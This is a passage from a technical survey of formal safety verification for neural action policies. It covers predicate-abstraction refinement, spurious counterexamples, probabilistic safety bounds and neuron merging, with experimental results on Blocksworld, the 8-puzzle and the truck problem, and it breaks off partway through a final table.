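Other problems had no such useful intermediate level of abstraction. On Racetrack, the program proved nothing until every state had its own cell, at which point the abstraction no longer simplified anything. On the truck problem, coarse predicates required an extremely large amount of computation.

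Policy predicate abstraction was often faster than ordinary predicate abstraction when there were many predicates, because a fixed policy visits far fewer states than all possible policies together. This advantage depends on the networks being small enough for the queries to run quickly. With few predicates, ordinary predicate abstraction was faster because its queries were simpler.

### Choosing only among applicable actions

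The 2022 method lets a network pick an action that is impossible in the current state, such as moving a block that has another on top. The run then stops, so a policy can count as safe because its run ended before reaching an unsafe state.

In practice, designers often make the policy choose the highest-scoring action among those that are possible. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, added this rule, called applicability filtering, to the method. It complicates the encoding of the choice. Without the filter, the chosen action must outscore every rival. With it, the chosen action must, for each rival,

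outscore the rival, or the rival must be impossible.

A rival is impossible if none of its operators applies, which means that at least one condition in each operator's guard fails. Marabou accepts such a constraint only as a list of alternatives, each a set of simple conditions that must all hold. If a rival has eight operators with three conditions each, there are 3^8 = 6,561 ways to choose one failing condition from every guard, and the list needs an entry for each.

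Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid this by writing one constraint per operator, which requires that either the chosen action outscores the rival or one of this operator's three conditions fails. Eight constraints with four alternatives each replace the long list and are equivalent to it. The program also removes alternatives that the current cell rules out.

The one-constraint-per-operator encoding made the largest difference. Of 27 policies, the unoptimised filter settled 7 within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes. The new encoding alone raised this to 17, and all the improvements together to 18. Without the filter, the program settled 19 in the same set of experiments. The running times, in seconds, vary much more than these totals suggest:

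| Policy (neurons per layer) | Filter, unoptimised | Filter, optimised | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks (16) | 8,550 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 blocks (64) | 29,202 | 214 | 14 |
| 6 blocks (16) | over limit | 22,756 | 98 |
| 6 blocks (32) | over limit | 7,620 | 68 |
| 6 blocks (64) | over limit | over limit | 613 |
| 8-puzzle (32) | over limit | 12,263 | 15,789 |

All six policies ignore move costs. The runs with the filter also stop at goal states, but Vinzent and Hoffmann report that this adds little time. They describe the optimised filter as close in performance to the unfiltered method, which is true for the 8-puzzle and the smallest Blocksworld policy. With six blocks, however, the filter made verification more than a hundred times slower.

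The program proved the 8-puzzle policy in the last row safe when run without the filter, then found a violation when run with it. The earlier proof was correct, but only because the policy could stall.

### Policies that are easier to query

The rest of the method does not depend on ReLU neurons, so it can handle any policy for which a solver can answer the transition queries. Putrich and colleagues tried formula networks, whose hidden neurons compute "and" or "or" over yes-or-no features of the state. They trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural policies and replaced Marabou with Z3.

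Within 24 hours per policy, the program settled 5 of the 26 original policies, proving 4 safe and 1 unsafe. It settled 12 of the formula networks trained to copy the originals' choices and 16 of those trained to copy their scores. In the most extreme case, the time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43 seconds.

The comparison favours the formula networks, because Putrich and colleagues trained several for each problem and counted the one with the best verification result. The 16 easier policies were also worse at their task. In the group with the most settled cases, the policies reached their goal in 57% of test runs on average, compared with 83% for the originals.

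The method also has a weakness in how it finds violations. For 18 of the 21 timeouts on the original policies, Putrich and colleagues found an unsafe run simply by sampling.

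## Detecting and removing spurious counterexamples

In 2023 Vinzent and colleagues automated the choice of predicates. Their program starts with none, so all states lie in one cell, and adds predicates whenever an abstract path to an unsafe cell proves spurious.

### Two ways for a path to fail

Take a delivery robot whose position x is 2 on the pavement, 3 at the kerb and 4 in the road. Its battery charge y is a whole number from 0 to 9. It has three actions:

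- Walk is possible when x = 2 and y is at least 1. It raises x by 1 and lowers y by 1.
- Cross is possible when x = 3. It raises x by 1.
- Wait is always possible and changes nothing.

On the pavement, the network always picks walk. At the kerb, it picks cross if the charge is 3 or less, and wait otherwise. The robot starts on the pavement with a charge of 5 or 6, and every state in the road is unsafe. The policy is safe, because every run reaches the kerb with a charge of 4 or 5 and stays there.

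Suppose the abstraction has one cell per position and ignores the charge. It then contains the path from pavement to kerb to road. The edge from the kerb to the road exists because the network makes the robot cross in some states of the kerb cell. Any such state, for example (3, 2), is called a witness for the edge. But a run from (2, 6) arrives at (3, 5), where the robot could cross but the network selects wait. Vinzent and colleagues call this policy-induced spuriousness, because the path fails only due to the action the network selects.

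A path can also fail because the environment lacks one of its transitions. If the pavement and the kerb shared a cell, the abstraction would contain a single step from that cell into the road. The robot cannot take this step from any start state under any policy, because it is not yet at the kerb. Standard refinement methods handle this case.

In principle, they could also handle the policy. "The network picks cross" is a condition on the state, like any guard, so a program could add it as a predicate. But each predicate of this kind would put another copy of the network into later edge queries. Vinzent and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), an earlier version of this work, expected those queries to quickly become infeasible. They based this on their experience with bounded model checking, although they concede that bounded model checking queries are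 harder. Their program instead uses bounds on single variables as predicates.

### The order of the checks

The search returns a start cell and a sequence of operators, such as walk and then cross. The program tests them as follows:

1. Test the environment without the network. For each operator in turn, ask the solver Z3 whether some start state in the start cell can take all the earlier steps and then satisfy this operator's guard. The unsafe condition counts as a final guard.
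2. If the answer is no at some point, add predicates for the guard that failed and search again.
3. If every answer is yes, take the concrete run that Z3 found and evaluate the network on each of its states.
4. If the network picks the required action every time, report a real violation. Otherwise, add predicates for the first state where it picks another action, and search again.

None of these Z3 queries contains the network, and evaluating a network on a single state takes almost no time. The test also does not depend on the cells that the abstract path visits after the first one. Many abstract paths may share a start cell and a sequence of operators, so each refinement can affect several of them at once.

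For the robot, the first search finds a path with no steps, because the only cell contains both start states and unsafe states. No start state is in the road, so the program adds the predicate x ≥ 4. The second search finds a one-step path, "cross," from the cell x ≤ 3. No start state satisfies the guard x = 3, so the program adds x = 3 as a predicate, which separates the pavement from the kerb.

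The third search finds the path walk, cross. The environment permits this sequence, and Z3 returns the run (2, 6), (3, 5), (4, 5). The network picks walk at (2, 6) but wait at (3, 5), so this time the path fails because of the policy.

### Separating the reached state from the witness

The program now needs predicates that distinguish the reached state (3, 5) from states where the network crosses. Vinzent and colleagues tried two methods.

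Witness splitting compares the reached state with the witness, here (3, 2), and makes a cut beside the witness in every variable where the two differ. They differ only in the charge, y, so the method adds one predicate, y > 2.

Concretization exclusion separates the reached state from all others without using the witness. It adds a bound on each side of every variable's value. For the reached state (3, 5), the bounds are x ≤ 2, x ≥ 4, y ≤ 4 and y ≥ 6, and only (3, 5) makes all four false. With 20 variables, this method can add 40 predicates at the reached state, compared with at most 20 for witness splitting.

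### Carrying predicates back to the start

Splitting the kerb cell at y > 2 does not remove the false path, because the pavement cell still has edges to both halves and the path can go through the half where the network crosses. The program must therefore also distinguish the pavement states by which half they lead to.

The program finds the condition to add by computing the weakest precondition, the most general condition on the state before a step that guarantees a given condition afterwards. Walking replaces y with y − 1, so the weakest precondition of y > 2 is y − 1 > 2, or y > 3. On a longer path, the program repeats this substitution back to the start and adds every condition it obtains. The condition y > 3 then holds for all states in a cell or for none of them, and if it holds, walking can only lead to cells where y > 2.

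The program carries a failed guard back in the same way. The abstract path may remain, but it must then fail at an earlier step, so it disappears after finitely many rounds. Vinzent and Hoffmann also tried carrying back the guards of all earlier steps, which removes the path in one round. In preliminary experiments, this added too many irrelevant predicates and slowed the program significantly.

In the robot example, the start states now lie in the pavement cell with y > 3. This cell also contains (2, 4), from which the robot would walk to (3, 3) and cross. The fourth search therefore again finds the sequence walk, cross, with (3, 3) as the witness for the second step. If Z3 returns the same run through (3, 5), witness splitting produces the predicate y > 3, which the program already has, and its weakest precondition, y > 4, which is new.

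In the fifth search, the start cell contains only charges of 5 or more. Walking leads to the kerb with a charge of at least 4, and the network always picks wait there. No path to the road remains, so the policy is safe.

Concretization exclusion also needs five searches if Z3 returns (3, 5) first. It isolates (3, 5) and then (3, 4), and ends with four cuts on the charge, whereas witness splitting ends with three.

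### Why testing one run is enough

Step 3 checks only the one run that Z3 returns. If the network does not follow that run, another run with the same operators may still be real.

Suppose the robot can also start with a charge of 4. The policy is then unsafe because the network produces the run (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 3). In the third search, Z3 may still return the run through (3, 5), in which case the program treats the path as spurious and adds y > 2 and y > 3. If the same thing happens in the fourth search, the program adds y > 4. The start state (2, 4) is then the only state in its cell, and the next abstract path into the road begins there. Since the test considers only start states in that cell, Z3 has to return the run through (3, 3), and the program reports the violation.

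Wrongly classifying a counterexample as spurious can delay the answer but cannot change it, because adding predicates never removes a real run from the abstraction, and the program reports a violation only after evaluating the network along the entire run.

The delay probably showed up in the experiments on the truck problem. When the policy network had 32 neurons per layer, 20 of the program's 22 rounds dealt with policy-induced spuriousness. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the program needed these rounds to find the right start state. All 22 rounds together took 64 seconds.

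An exact test would check whether the network follows any run with the given operators. Like bounded model checking, this requires one copy of the network per step. In their 2026 extension to random outcomes, Vinzent and colleagues note that a solver query can express this test, and report that checks for policy-induced spuriousness can take a long time. On the truck problem, these checks took almost all the time spent analysing counterexamples, although that analysis was at most 21% of the total running time.

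### Why the loop ends

Vinzent and colleagues prove that their loop is complete, meaning that it finds a real violation or proves safety after finitely many rounds, whatever predicates it starts with. Each refinement separates at least two concrete states that previously shared a cell, so the number of non-empty cells rises by at least one. A system with N states has at most N non-empty cells, so N − 1 refinements are always enough. The robot has 30 states, and the loop needed four refinements.

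The witnesses along the abstract path show why two states always separate. Each edge has a witness state whose successor lies in the same cell as the next edge's witness, although the successor and that next witness may be different states. Two outcomes are possible after a refinement.

- The new predicates break this chain at some step, so a witness's successor no longer shares a cell with the next witness. In the robot's third search, the first witness may be (2, 6). Its successor (3, 5) shared the kerb cell with the next witness, (3, 2), until y > 2 separated them.
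- The chain remains intact. The weakest preconditions then guarantee that the start state of the tested run no longer shares a cell with the first witness. In the fourth search, these states are (2, 6) and (2, 4), and y > 4 separates them.

On problems with millions of states, the bound of N − 1 is much too large to predict running times.

If the states are continuous, the argument no longer shows that the loop ends, because each refinement still separates two states but there are infinitely many to separate. Suppose the robot's charge is a real number and is still between 4 and 5 when it reaches the kerb. The network makes the robot cross at any charge up to 3. If the solver returns witnesses with charges 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on, witness splitting cuts at each of these values and never reaches 3. Excluding one reached state at a time doesn't help either, because infinitely many remain.

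Cutting the cell halfway between the witness and the reached state would settle this example. A cut between 3 and 4 completes the proof. Any other cut removes more than half of the part of the cell on one side of that gap, so only a few cuts can miss the gap. But this method relies on a positive safety margin and a policy that switches at one value of a single variable.

The loop can still succeed on continuous states. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues were the first to run it with real-valued state variables, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024). They tested it on the Turtlebot, a small robot that measures its distance from obstacles and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Their model over-approximates how the measurements change. They proved that one neural policy never drives into an obstacle, and the proof took about the same time however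 many steps away the nearest obstacle was at the start.

### Saving network queries

In every round of a safety proof except the last, the program needs to find only one path to an unsafe cell. If it finds one early, it can skip many of the slow network queries.

It therefore always expands the cell that appears closest to an unsafe one. It estimates this distance by counting the predicates whose truth values in the cell differ from those implied by the unsafe condition. For the robot, being in the road implies that x ≥ 3 and x ≥ 4 are both true, so the pavement cells have distance 2, the kerb cells 1 and the road cells 0, whatever the charge.

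This estimate is useless on the truck problem. The unsafe condition there is a single flag that marks an overloaded crossing, so, as Vinzent and Hoffmann explain, the count shows only whether a cell is unsafe.

The program also reuses results from earlier rounds. If cell A had no edge to cell B for some action, no part of A has an edge to any part of B for that action. If there was an edge, its witness is in one part of A and the witness's successor is in one part of B, so there is still an edge between those two parts. The program needs new queries only for the remaining pairs.

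### Results on 27 policies

Vinzent and colleagues tested the loop on nine planning problems. For each problem, they used three policies, which were networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. Every run had limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes, the same as in 2022. They also tried six of nuXmv's algorithms.

| Method | Policies settled | Proved safe | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
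| Witness splitting | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Witness splitting without reused edges | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Concretization exclusion | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Witness splitting without the distance estimate | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| nuXmv, all algorithms together | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The distance estimate greatly reduced the time needed to find a violation, from 28,757 seconds to 169 for an 8-block policy with 16 neurons per layer. Reusing edges usually saved much less time, and in one case it increased the time from 20,036 seconds to 29,156. Reuse changes which witnesses the program has, and therefore where it cuts.

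Concretization exclusion was faster than witness splitting on 11 of the 17 policies that both methods settled. It found the 8-block violation in 10 seconds because it needed only 4 rounds, while witness splitting needed 13. But it scaled worse. On a 6-block policy with 16 neurons per layer, it took 27,314 seconds to prove safety, compared with 2,413 for witness splitting.

The comparison with nuXmv is more mixed for violations than for proofs:

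| Policy (neurons per layer) | Steps to violation | Witness splitting | Fastest nuXmv algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, ignores costs (16) | 2 | 281 s | 17 s |
| 8 blocks, reads costs (16) | 2 | 169 s | 8 s |
| 8-puzzle, reads costs (16) | 4 | 8,039 s | 811 s |
| Truck (16) | 1 | 1.3 s | 246 s |
| Truck (32) | 1 | 64 s | 1,500 s |
| Truck (64) | 1 | 1.4 s | 16 s |

None of these violations takes more than four steps, so the experiment reveals little about how the methods compare on long ones.

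Five of the six nuXmv algorithms can in principle prove safety. One of them, explicit predicate abstraction with CEGAR, is the most similar to the new method, and it did not finish on any policy. Vinzent and colleagues take the poor results of nuXmv's predicate abstraction as strong evidence that CEGAR needs techniques designed for neural networks. Jain and colleagues later replaced the networks with tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Several nuXmv algorithms then became competitive, but explicit predicate abstraction still ran out of memory on every planning problem. Its failure on neural policies may therefore have causes besides the networks.

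The quality of the policies also limits what the results show. According to Jain and colleagues, neither the 8-puzzle policies nor the truck policies ever reach their goal. These policies account for 7 of the 20 settled cases, including two of the 14 safety proofs. Both proofs hold only if the policy is allowed to stall, since Vinzent and Hoffmann's applicability filter exposed a violation in each case. The other 12 proofs are all for Blocksworld.

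Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions. Three of the settled policies, all for the 8-puzzle, needed 87, 123 and 128. But the program ran out of time on an 8-block policy with 64 neurons per layer after adding only 14 predicates, because the cells were still large, which made the queries slow. The number of predicates is therefore only a rough guide to whether the program will finish.

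The share of possible predicates that a proof uses shows how much abstraction is left. On these problems, every predicate the program adds compares one variable with a constant, so there is a largest possible set, and using all of it gives every state its own cell. Vinzent and Hoffmann report that the Blocksworld proofs used between 10% and 44% of this set. The two 8-puzzle proofs used 90% and 93%, so their abstractions were almost as detailed as the original system.

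### Cutting only the relevant variables

Witness splitting splits every variable where the witness and the reached state differ, even if the network's choice does not depend on it. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tries to find the variables that do affect the choice.

Suppose the robot's state also includes the number z of parcels it carries. The witness is (3, 2, 7) and the reached state is (3, 5, 1). Ordinary witness splitting adds y > 2 and z < 7, although the network's choice depends only on the charge.

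The new method starts at the witness and lets the variables move some fraction of the way towards the reached state. It uses Marabou to check whether the network can then pick another action. Halfway, y can rise to 3 and z can fall to 4, but the network still picks cross. At two thirds, y can reach 4, where the network picks wait. A binary search finds the smallest fraction at which the network can pick another action, to within 0.05.

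At that fraction, the program lets the variables vary one after another, starting with the one that affects the network's outputs least. If the action cannot change, the variable is irrelevant and stays free. Otherwise, the variable is relevant and the program fixes it again. Here z is irrelevant and y is relevant, so the program cuts only in y.

Vinzent and colleagues tested this on 18 of the earlier policies, with ten random seeds per configuration. It reduced the number of predicates added because of the policy but left the total almost unchanged. The table gives averages for four of the policies, with ordinary witness splitting before each arrow and the selective version after it.

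| Policy (neurons per layer) | Rounds | Predicates added because of the policy | All predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, reads costs (16) | 12 → 18 | 14 → 8 | 25 → 24 |
| 6 blocks, reads costs (16) | 20 → 31 | 30 → 17 | 48 → 45 |
| 8 blocks, ignores costs (16) | 36 → 52 | 27 → 11 | 62 → 62 |
| 8-puzzle, ignores costs (32) | 72 → 88 | 29 → 28 | 126 → 128 |

The program later made up for most of the omitted predicates when it refined paths that the environment did not permit. These problems seem to need roughly the same distinctions between states, whichever kind of failure leads the program to those distinctions.

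No method was consistently fastest. Of the 16 policies that at least one configuration settled, configurations with the relevance test were fastest on 7, and those that cut every differing variable were fastest on 5. A simpler rule, which cuts only the variable with the largest effect on the network's outputs, was fastest on 3, and choosing the variables and cutting points at random was fastest on 1. On 9 policies, every configuration, including the random one, had an average time of the same order of magnitude as the best. Vinzent and colleagues suggest that the test problems may be too small for the choice of predicates to matter much.

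The position of the cut had a clearer effect. Among the configurations that cut every differing variable, cutting beside the witness was faster on 11 policies than cutting halfway to the reached state. Halfway cuts may land closer to the network's decision boundary, but they are not guaranteed to.

The repeated runs also show that the results depend heavily on which paths and witnesses the program happens to find. For every configuration, the standard deviation was of the same order as the average time on at least half of the 16 policies. Ordinary witness splitting proved one 6-block policy safe in 1,324 seconds in the first experiment, but averaged about 32,000 seconds on it over ten seeds, with each timeout counted as 24 hours. For an 8-block policy that the first experiment left unsettled, the reported average implies that one run in ten succeeded. The first experiment's total of 20 settled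 policies comes from one run per policy, so a difference of one or two policies between methods may be due to chance.

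## Safety bounds when outcomes are random

Under the methods described so far, a policy is unsafe if even one path leads to an unsafe state, however unlikely that path is. In Blocksworld, for example, blocks sometimes drop onto the table by chance, and a verifier that ignores probabilities treats a rare drop like a certain one. It is often more useful to check whether the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a given bound. The 2026 extension by Vinzent and colleagues does this for unlimited time.

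### Policy, adversary and chance

As before, the network selects an action label, which several operators may share. An adversary is a rule that chooses, in each state, which of the operators with that label to run, from those that can run there. The outcome of that operator is random, with known probabilities. A policy is safe for a bound p if, from every start state and under every adversary, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most p.

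When outcomes are random, the abstract transition for an action leads from one cell to a list of cells, one for each outcome. To include this transition, the solver has to find a single state in the source cell where the network selects the action and each outcome leads to its listed cell. This adds little running time, probably because most operators have only a few outcomes.

The adversary has more freedom in the abstraction than in the real system, because at each step it can choose the worst state in the current cell, even if this contradicts its earlier choices. The highest unsafe probability in the abstraction is therefore an upper bound on the real one, and if this bound is at most p, the policy is safe.

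If it is higher, the program has an abstract counterexample, which consists of an adversary and a start cell. One path is usually not enough to show that the probability exceeds the bound. Suppose a robot repeats a task forever and has a 1% chance of an accident each time. The most likely unsafe path, an accident on the first attempt, has a probability of only 0.01. The first n unsafe paths together have probability

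1 − 0.99ⁿ,

so it takes 69 of them to exceed a bound of 0.5 and 459 to exceed 0.99. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) uses a similar loop to argue that such sets can be too large to explain a failure to a person. A program can still use them, because finitely many paths are always enough to exceed a bound that the total probability exceeds.

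### Real paths without a common start state

A set of paths can be spurious even if every path in it is real. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a footbridge with a load w between 1 and 10. Its first step takes it to the left edge with probability 0.3, to the right edge with 0.3, and safely across with 0.4. On the left, a weak plank breaks if w is 7 or more. On the right, the wind tips the robot into the river if w is 4 or less. Otherwise the robot gets across.

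Suppose the bound is 0.5 and the abstraction has one cell per position but ignores the load. The adversary can assume a heavy load on the left and a light one on the right, which gives two paths into the river with a total probability of 0.6. Each path is real, since a robot with load 8 can fall on the left and one with load 2 on the right. But no single load makes both falls possible, so the true probability is at most 0.3 and the counterexample is spurious.

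The policy can cause the same problem. Suppose the plank holds, there is no wind, and the environment allows the robot to step off either edge with any load. If the network makes the robot step off the left edge only with a load of at least 7, and off the right edge only with a load of at most 4, there is no start state from which both falls can happen.

A probabilistic counterexample can therefore be spurious in four ways:

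| | Because of the environment | Because of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| One path | No start state can follow it. | The environment permits it, but the network picks another action on the way. |
| The set of paths | Each path is possible, but no start state allows enough of them. | The environment allows enough of them from one start state, but the network does not. |

### Testing the set

The checks that don't involve the network go back to *Probabilistic CEGAR* (2008), by Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang. In the full method, the program tests a counterexample as follows:

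1. List the abstract unsafe paths in order of decreasing probability. For each one, check whether the environment permits it from some start state. If not, refine as in the non-probabilistic method.
2. Once the listed probabilities add up to more than the bound, find the start state that allows the largest total. This is a weighted problem in which a solver satisfies the most valuable combination of conditions, here the conditions for following each path.
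3. If this total exceeds the bound, go on to step 4. If it would stay within the bound even after adding the probability of all unlisted paths, the counterexample is spurious, so split the start cell. In between, list more paths and repeat step 2.
4. Test each path in the best combination against the network. If the network leaves a path, refine by witness splitting.
5. Ask whether the network can produce all these paths from one common start state. If so, the policy is unsafe. If not, split the start cell.

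On the bridge, the best start state in step 2 allows only one fall, with probability 0.3, and there are no unlisted paths, so the program splits the start cell. If unlisted paths had a probability of 0.25, the total could still reach 0.55, and the program would have to examine them before splitting the cell. To avoid searching forever, it stops adding paths once the listed ones exceed the bound and the least likely of them has a probability below 0.00001. It then refines without determining whether the counterexample is real.

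To split the start cell, the program collects start states that can follow different paths and cuts between their values in every variable. If it has load 8 for the left fall and load 2 for the right fall, it adds the predicate w ≤ 2. Robots in the cell with w ≤ 2 can fall only on the right, but the cell with w > 2 still contains loads 3 and 4 and the heavy loads, so its abstract probability remains 0.6. If the next two rounds return loads 3 and 4 for the right fall, the program adds w ≤ 3 and then w ≤ 4. Every start cell then has a probability of at most 0.3, which proves the policy safe for the bound of 0.5. If the solver had returned load 4 first, one cut would have been enough.

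These cuts work quickly here because the load never changes, so the same predicates also divide the cells at the two edges. In general, splitting the start cell may not remove the counterexample. Hermanns and colleagues note this about their own version, which separates the start states with more general conditions.

Step 5 can also reject a real counterexample, because the program chooses the best combination of paths without considering the network, and another combination might exceed the bound under the policy. An exact test would have to include the network in the search for the best combination, which few solvers support. As in the non-probabilistic method, a wrong rejection only causes more refinement, and Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still ends with a correct answer.

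### From one bound to an interval

The program can also estimate the unsafe probability when the user gives no bound. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and tests a bound of 0. When it confirms a set of paths from one start state, their total probability becomes the new lower limit, and it tests a higher bound. When it finds a set spurious, it refines the abstraction, which can reduce the upper limit. It keeps its predicates throughout and stops when the limits are at most 0.05 apart.

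In the bridge example, the program first confirms the left fall, which raises the lower bound to 0.3. The abstraction gives an upper bound of 0.6, and the three cuts reduce it to 0.3. The interval is valid at every stage, so a run that exceeds its time limit still produces valid bounds.

The incremental search is often nearly as fast as testing one bound directly, and sometimes it succeeds when the direct test doesn't. For a 4-block policy with 32 neurons per layer, a direct test of the bound 0.5 exceeded the resource limits, but the incremental search proved it in 2,056 seconds. A direct test can be faster when the bound is far above the true probability. For another policy of the same size, the direct test proved the bound 0.5 in 399 seconds, compared with 1,145 seconds for the incremental search.

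### Results on 32 instances

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on Blocksworld, the 8-puzzle and the truck problem, all changed so that random outcomes affect safety. For example, the truck may drop a package whenever it loads more than one. The 32 instances differ in the problem, the network and whether the policy uses the applicability filter, which restricts it to possible actions. The limits were again 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

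The program completed the analysis on 16 instances. These are some of its results:

| Policy (neurons per layer) | Filter | Unsafe probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, reads costs (16) | no | 0.34 to 0.36 | 44 s |
| 4 blocks, ignores costs (64) | no | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 blocks, ignores costs (32) | no | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 8-puzzle, ignores costs (16) | no | 0.95 to 1 | 5,434 s |
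| 4 blocks, reads costs (16) | yes | 0.34 to 0.42 | over limit |
| 4 blocks, ignores costs (32) | yes | 0.19 to 1 | over limit |
| Truck, all four instances | both | 0.10 to 1 | over limit |

In 10 of the 16 complete analyses, the failure probability has a lower limit of at least 0.95 and an upper limit of 1. In these cases the program showed that the policy almost certainly fails from some start state, which is easier than proving a low failure probability. Only 9 of the 32 instances have an upper limit below 1, eight of them with four blocks and one with six. Ten instances, including all four for the truck, ended with an interval from 0.10 to 1, which gives no safety guarantee.

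The lower limits also show that every policy tested has at least a 10% chance of reaching an unsafe state from its worst start state, and the smallest upper limit is 19%. The experiment therefore does not show whether the method could prove a failure probability as low as one in a thousand. Such a small upper limit might be easier to prove for a policy that stays far from danger, but it could also require the program to rule out many unlikely paths.

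Large numbers of unlikely paths were already a problem. In six instances, the program spent more than half its time analysing counterexamples, and five of these runs exceeded the limits. A workshop version of the paper by Vinzent and colleagues reports that, for one 6-block policy, the program listed 420,997 paths and spent 43,043 seconds, almost the full 12 hours, on counterexamples. The largest sets of paths all arose before the listed probabilities exceeded the bound, so the cutoff for unlikely paths could not help. The filter made such sets more common, and 9 of the 13 instances with it exceeded the limits, compared with 7 of the 19 without it.

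Counterexample analysis took only a small part of the time on the ten instances with the widest interval. On the six 8-puzzle instances among them, it took between 10 and 191 seconds. The program listed at most two paths in any of these runs. Most of the time must have gone into building and searching the abstraction, where the many network queries occur.

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general probabilistic model checkers. Only Storm finished any instance. It took 180 seconds on a 6-block policy with 16 neurons per layer, whereas the new method took less than 80. None of the five accepts a neural network as input, so they had to describe each network as a system that computes its neurons step by step, and for three of the tools they also had to round the neurons' values. This direct translation fails, but one designed for these tools might do better.

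Probabilistic CEGAR had done better against a model checker on systems without neural networks. Hermanns and colleagues' program analysed a wireless protocol with 12.6 million states in 306 seconds, while the model checker PRISM took 2,024 seconds. When they increased the maximum sending time, their program took 311 seconds and PRISM took more than two hours. But PRISM was faster on a file-transfer protocol where most details affected the answer, taking 26 seconds while their program took 91.

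### Continuous states over a fixed number of steps

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) bounds the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps for continuous states, which the 2026 method does not yet cover. The policy and environment are deterministic, and the randomness comes from faults in executing actions. In the experiments, each action had a 20% chance of running twice.

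With two outcomes per step, a single start state has at most 2⁷ = 128 runs of seven steps, so a program could compute its failure probability by following them all. But there are infinitely many start states, so Bacci and Parker group them into boxes and split each box until the network picks a single action in each part. For each part, the program computes one box that contains the next states if the action runs normally (probability 0.8) and another if it runs twice (probability 0.2). It then assumes that the state is in the worst part at every step, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability for each start box.

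They applied this to a pendulum and a cart-pole, each with a network of three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and reached a horizon of seven steps. The pendulum's abstraction had up to about 160,000 states and took roughly 50 minutes to analyze, while the cart-pole's had up to about 75,000 and took roughly 30 minutes. For some pendulum start regions the upper bound was 0, so no combination of faults can cause a failure within seven steps of starting there.

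The program refines the abstraction by splitting start boxes whose bounds are too high and recomputing their bounds. It doesn't test whether a counterexample is real, and it computes no lower bounds, so a high bound may mean either that the policy is dangerous or that the boxes are too large. Splitting the pendulum's boxes 50 times lowered many bounds and revealed new safe regions, but it increased the abstraction to about 225,000 states.

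In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker study policies that choose actions at random. Such a policy might move left with probability 0.6 in one part of a box and 0.8 in another. The abstraction stores the range of probabilities and assumes the worst value, and refinement splits boxes according to how widely the probabilities vary. This again gives only upper bounds, for horizons of 6 to 20 steps. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues also verify random policies, but train them on abstract states from the beginning.

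A short horizon is a serious limitation for a controller that makes many decisions per second, but for some tasks an unlimited horizon would be no better. If faults can topple a pole from every state with at least some fixed positive probability, the pole will eventually fall with probability 1, however good the policy is. A bound over an unlimited horizon is more informative for tasks that end, such as stacking a set of blocks.

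## Abstracting and refining the network itself

The methods described so far simplify the state space, but CEGAR can also simplify the policy network. A program replaces the network with a smaller one whose output is never lower, then checks the smaller network. If the check raises a false alarm, the program restores some of the detail and tries again. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz built such a method on top of Marabou in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019).

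### Merging neurons

The method checks whether a network's output y can exceed a threshold c for any input in a given region. Adding a few neurons puts questions about several outputs into this form. For example, "score 2 beats score 1" becomes "y₂ − y₁ is above 0". If a smaller network's output is never lower than the original's and never exceeds c, the original's output never exceeds c either.

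Take a network with two inputs, p and q, both between 0 and 1:

y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃, where

- h₁ = ReLU(3p − q),
- h₂ = ReLU(2p − q),
- h₃ = ReLU(q − p).

Raising any of the three neurons raises y. To merge them, the program takes the largest weight on each input, which is 3 for p and 1 for q, and adds up the outgoing weights, 1 + 1 + 1. The result has a single neuron:

y' = 3 · ReLU(3p + q).

At p = 1 and q = 0, the original output is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 and the merged output is 9. The merged output is three times the merged neuron's value, which is at least as large as each of the three original values, so it is never lower than the original output.

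This argument requires non-negative inputs. At p = −1 and q = 0, the original output is 1 but the merged output is 0. The outputs of an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, but raw inputs can be, in which case a program has to shift them and adjust the biases to compensate.

In a deeper network, raising one neuron can raise some later neurons and lower others, so its effect on the output may vary. The program therefore works backwards from the output and replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies, which have the same incoming weights but each keep only some of the outgoing ones. Suppose a neuron feeds two later neurons with weights 2 and −3, and raising either of those raises the output. Raising the copy that keeps the weight 2 then raises the output, while raising the copy that keeps −3 lowers it. Together the two copies have the same effect as the original neuron.

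After this step, each neuron's outgoing weights are all positive or all negative, and increasing its value either always raises the output or always lowers it. The program merges only neurons that are in the same layer and match in both respects. The merged neuron gets the maximum of their incoming weights if they raise the output, and the minimum if they lower it. Its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs, which is why the signs must match. Two neurons with values 1 and 0 and outgoing weights 3 and −1 contribute 3, but a merged neuron with value 1 and weight 3 − 1 = 2 would contribute only 2.

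An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. Copying neurons can increase this to 1,200, and merging them as far as possible then leaves at most four per layer, or 24 in total.

### Choosing which neurons to split

Suppose the example network is safe if y never exceeds 7. The table gives the outputs at the four corners of the input square. The original network and both simplified versions reach their maximum at a corner because they add up ReLUs with positive weights.

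| Input (p, q) | Original network | All three neurons merged | Only h₁ and h₂ merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
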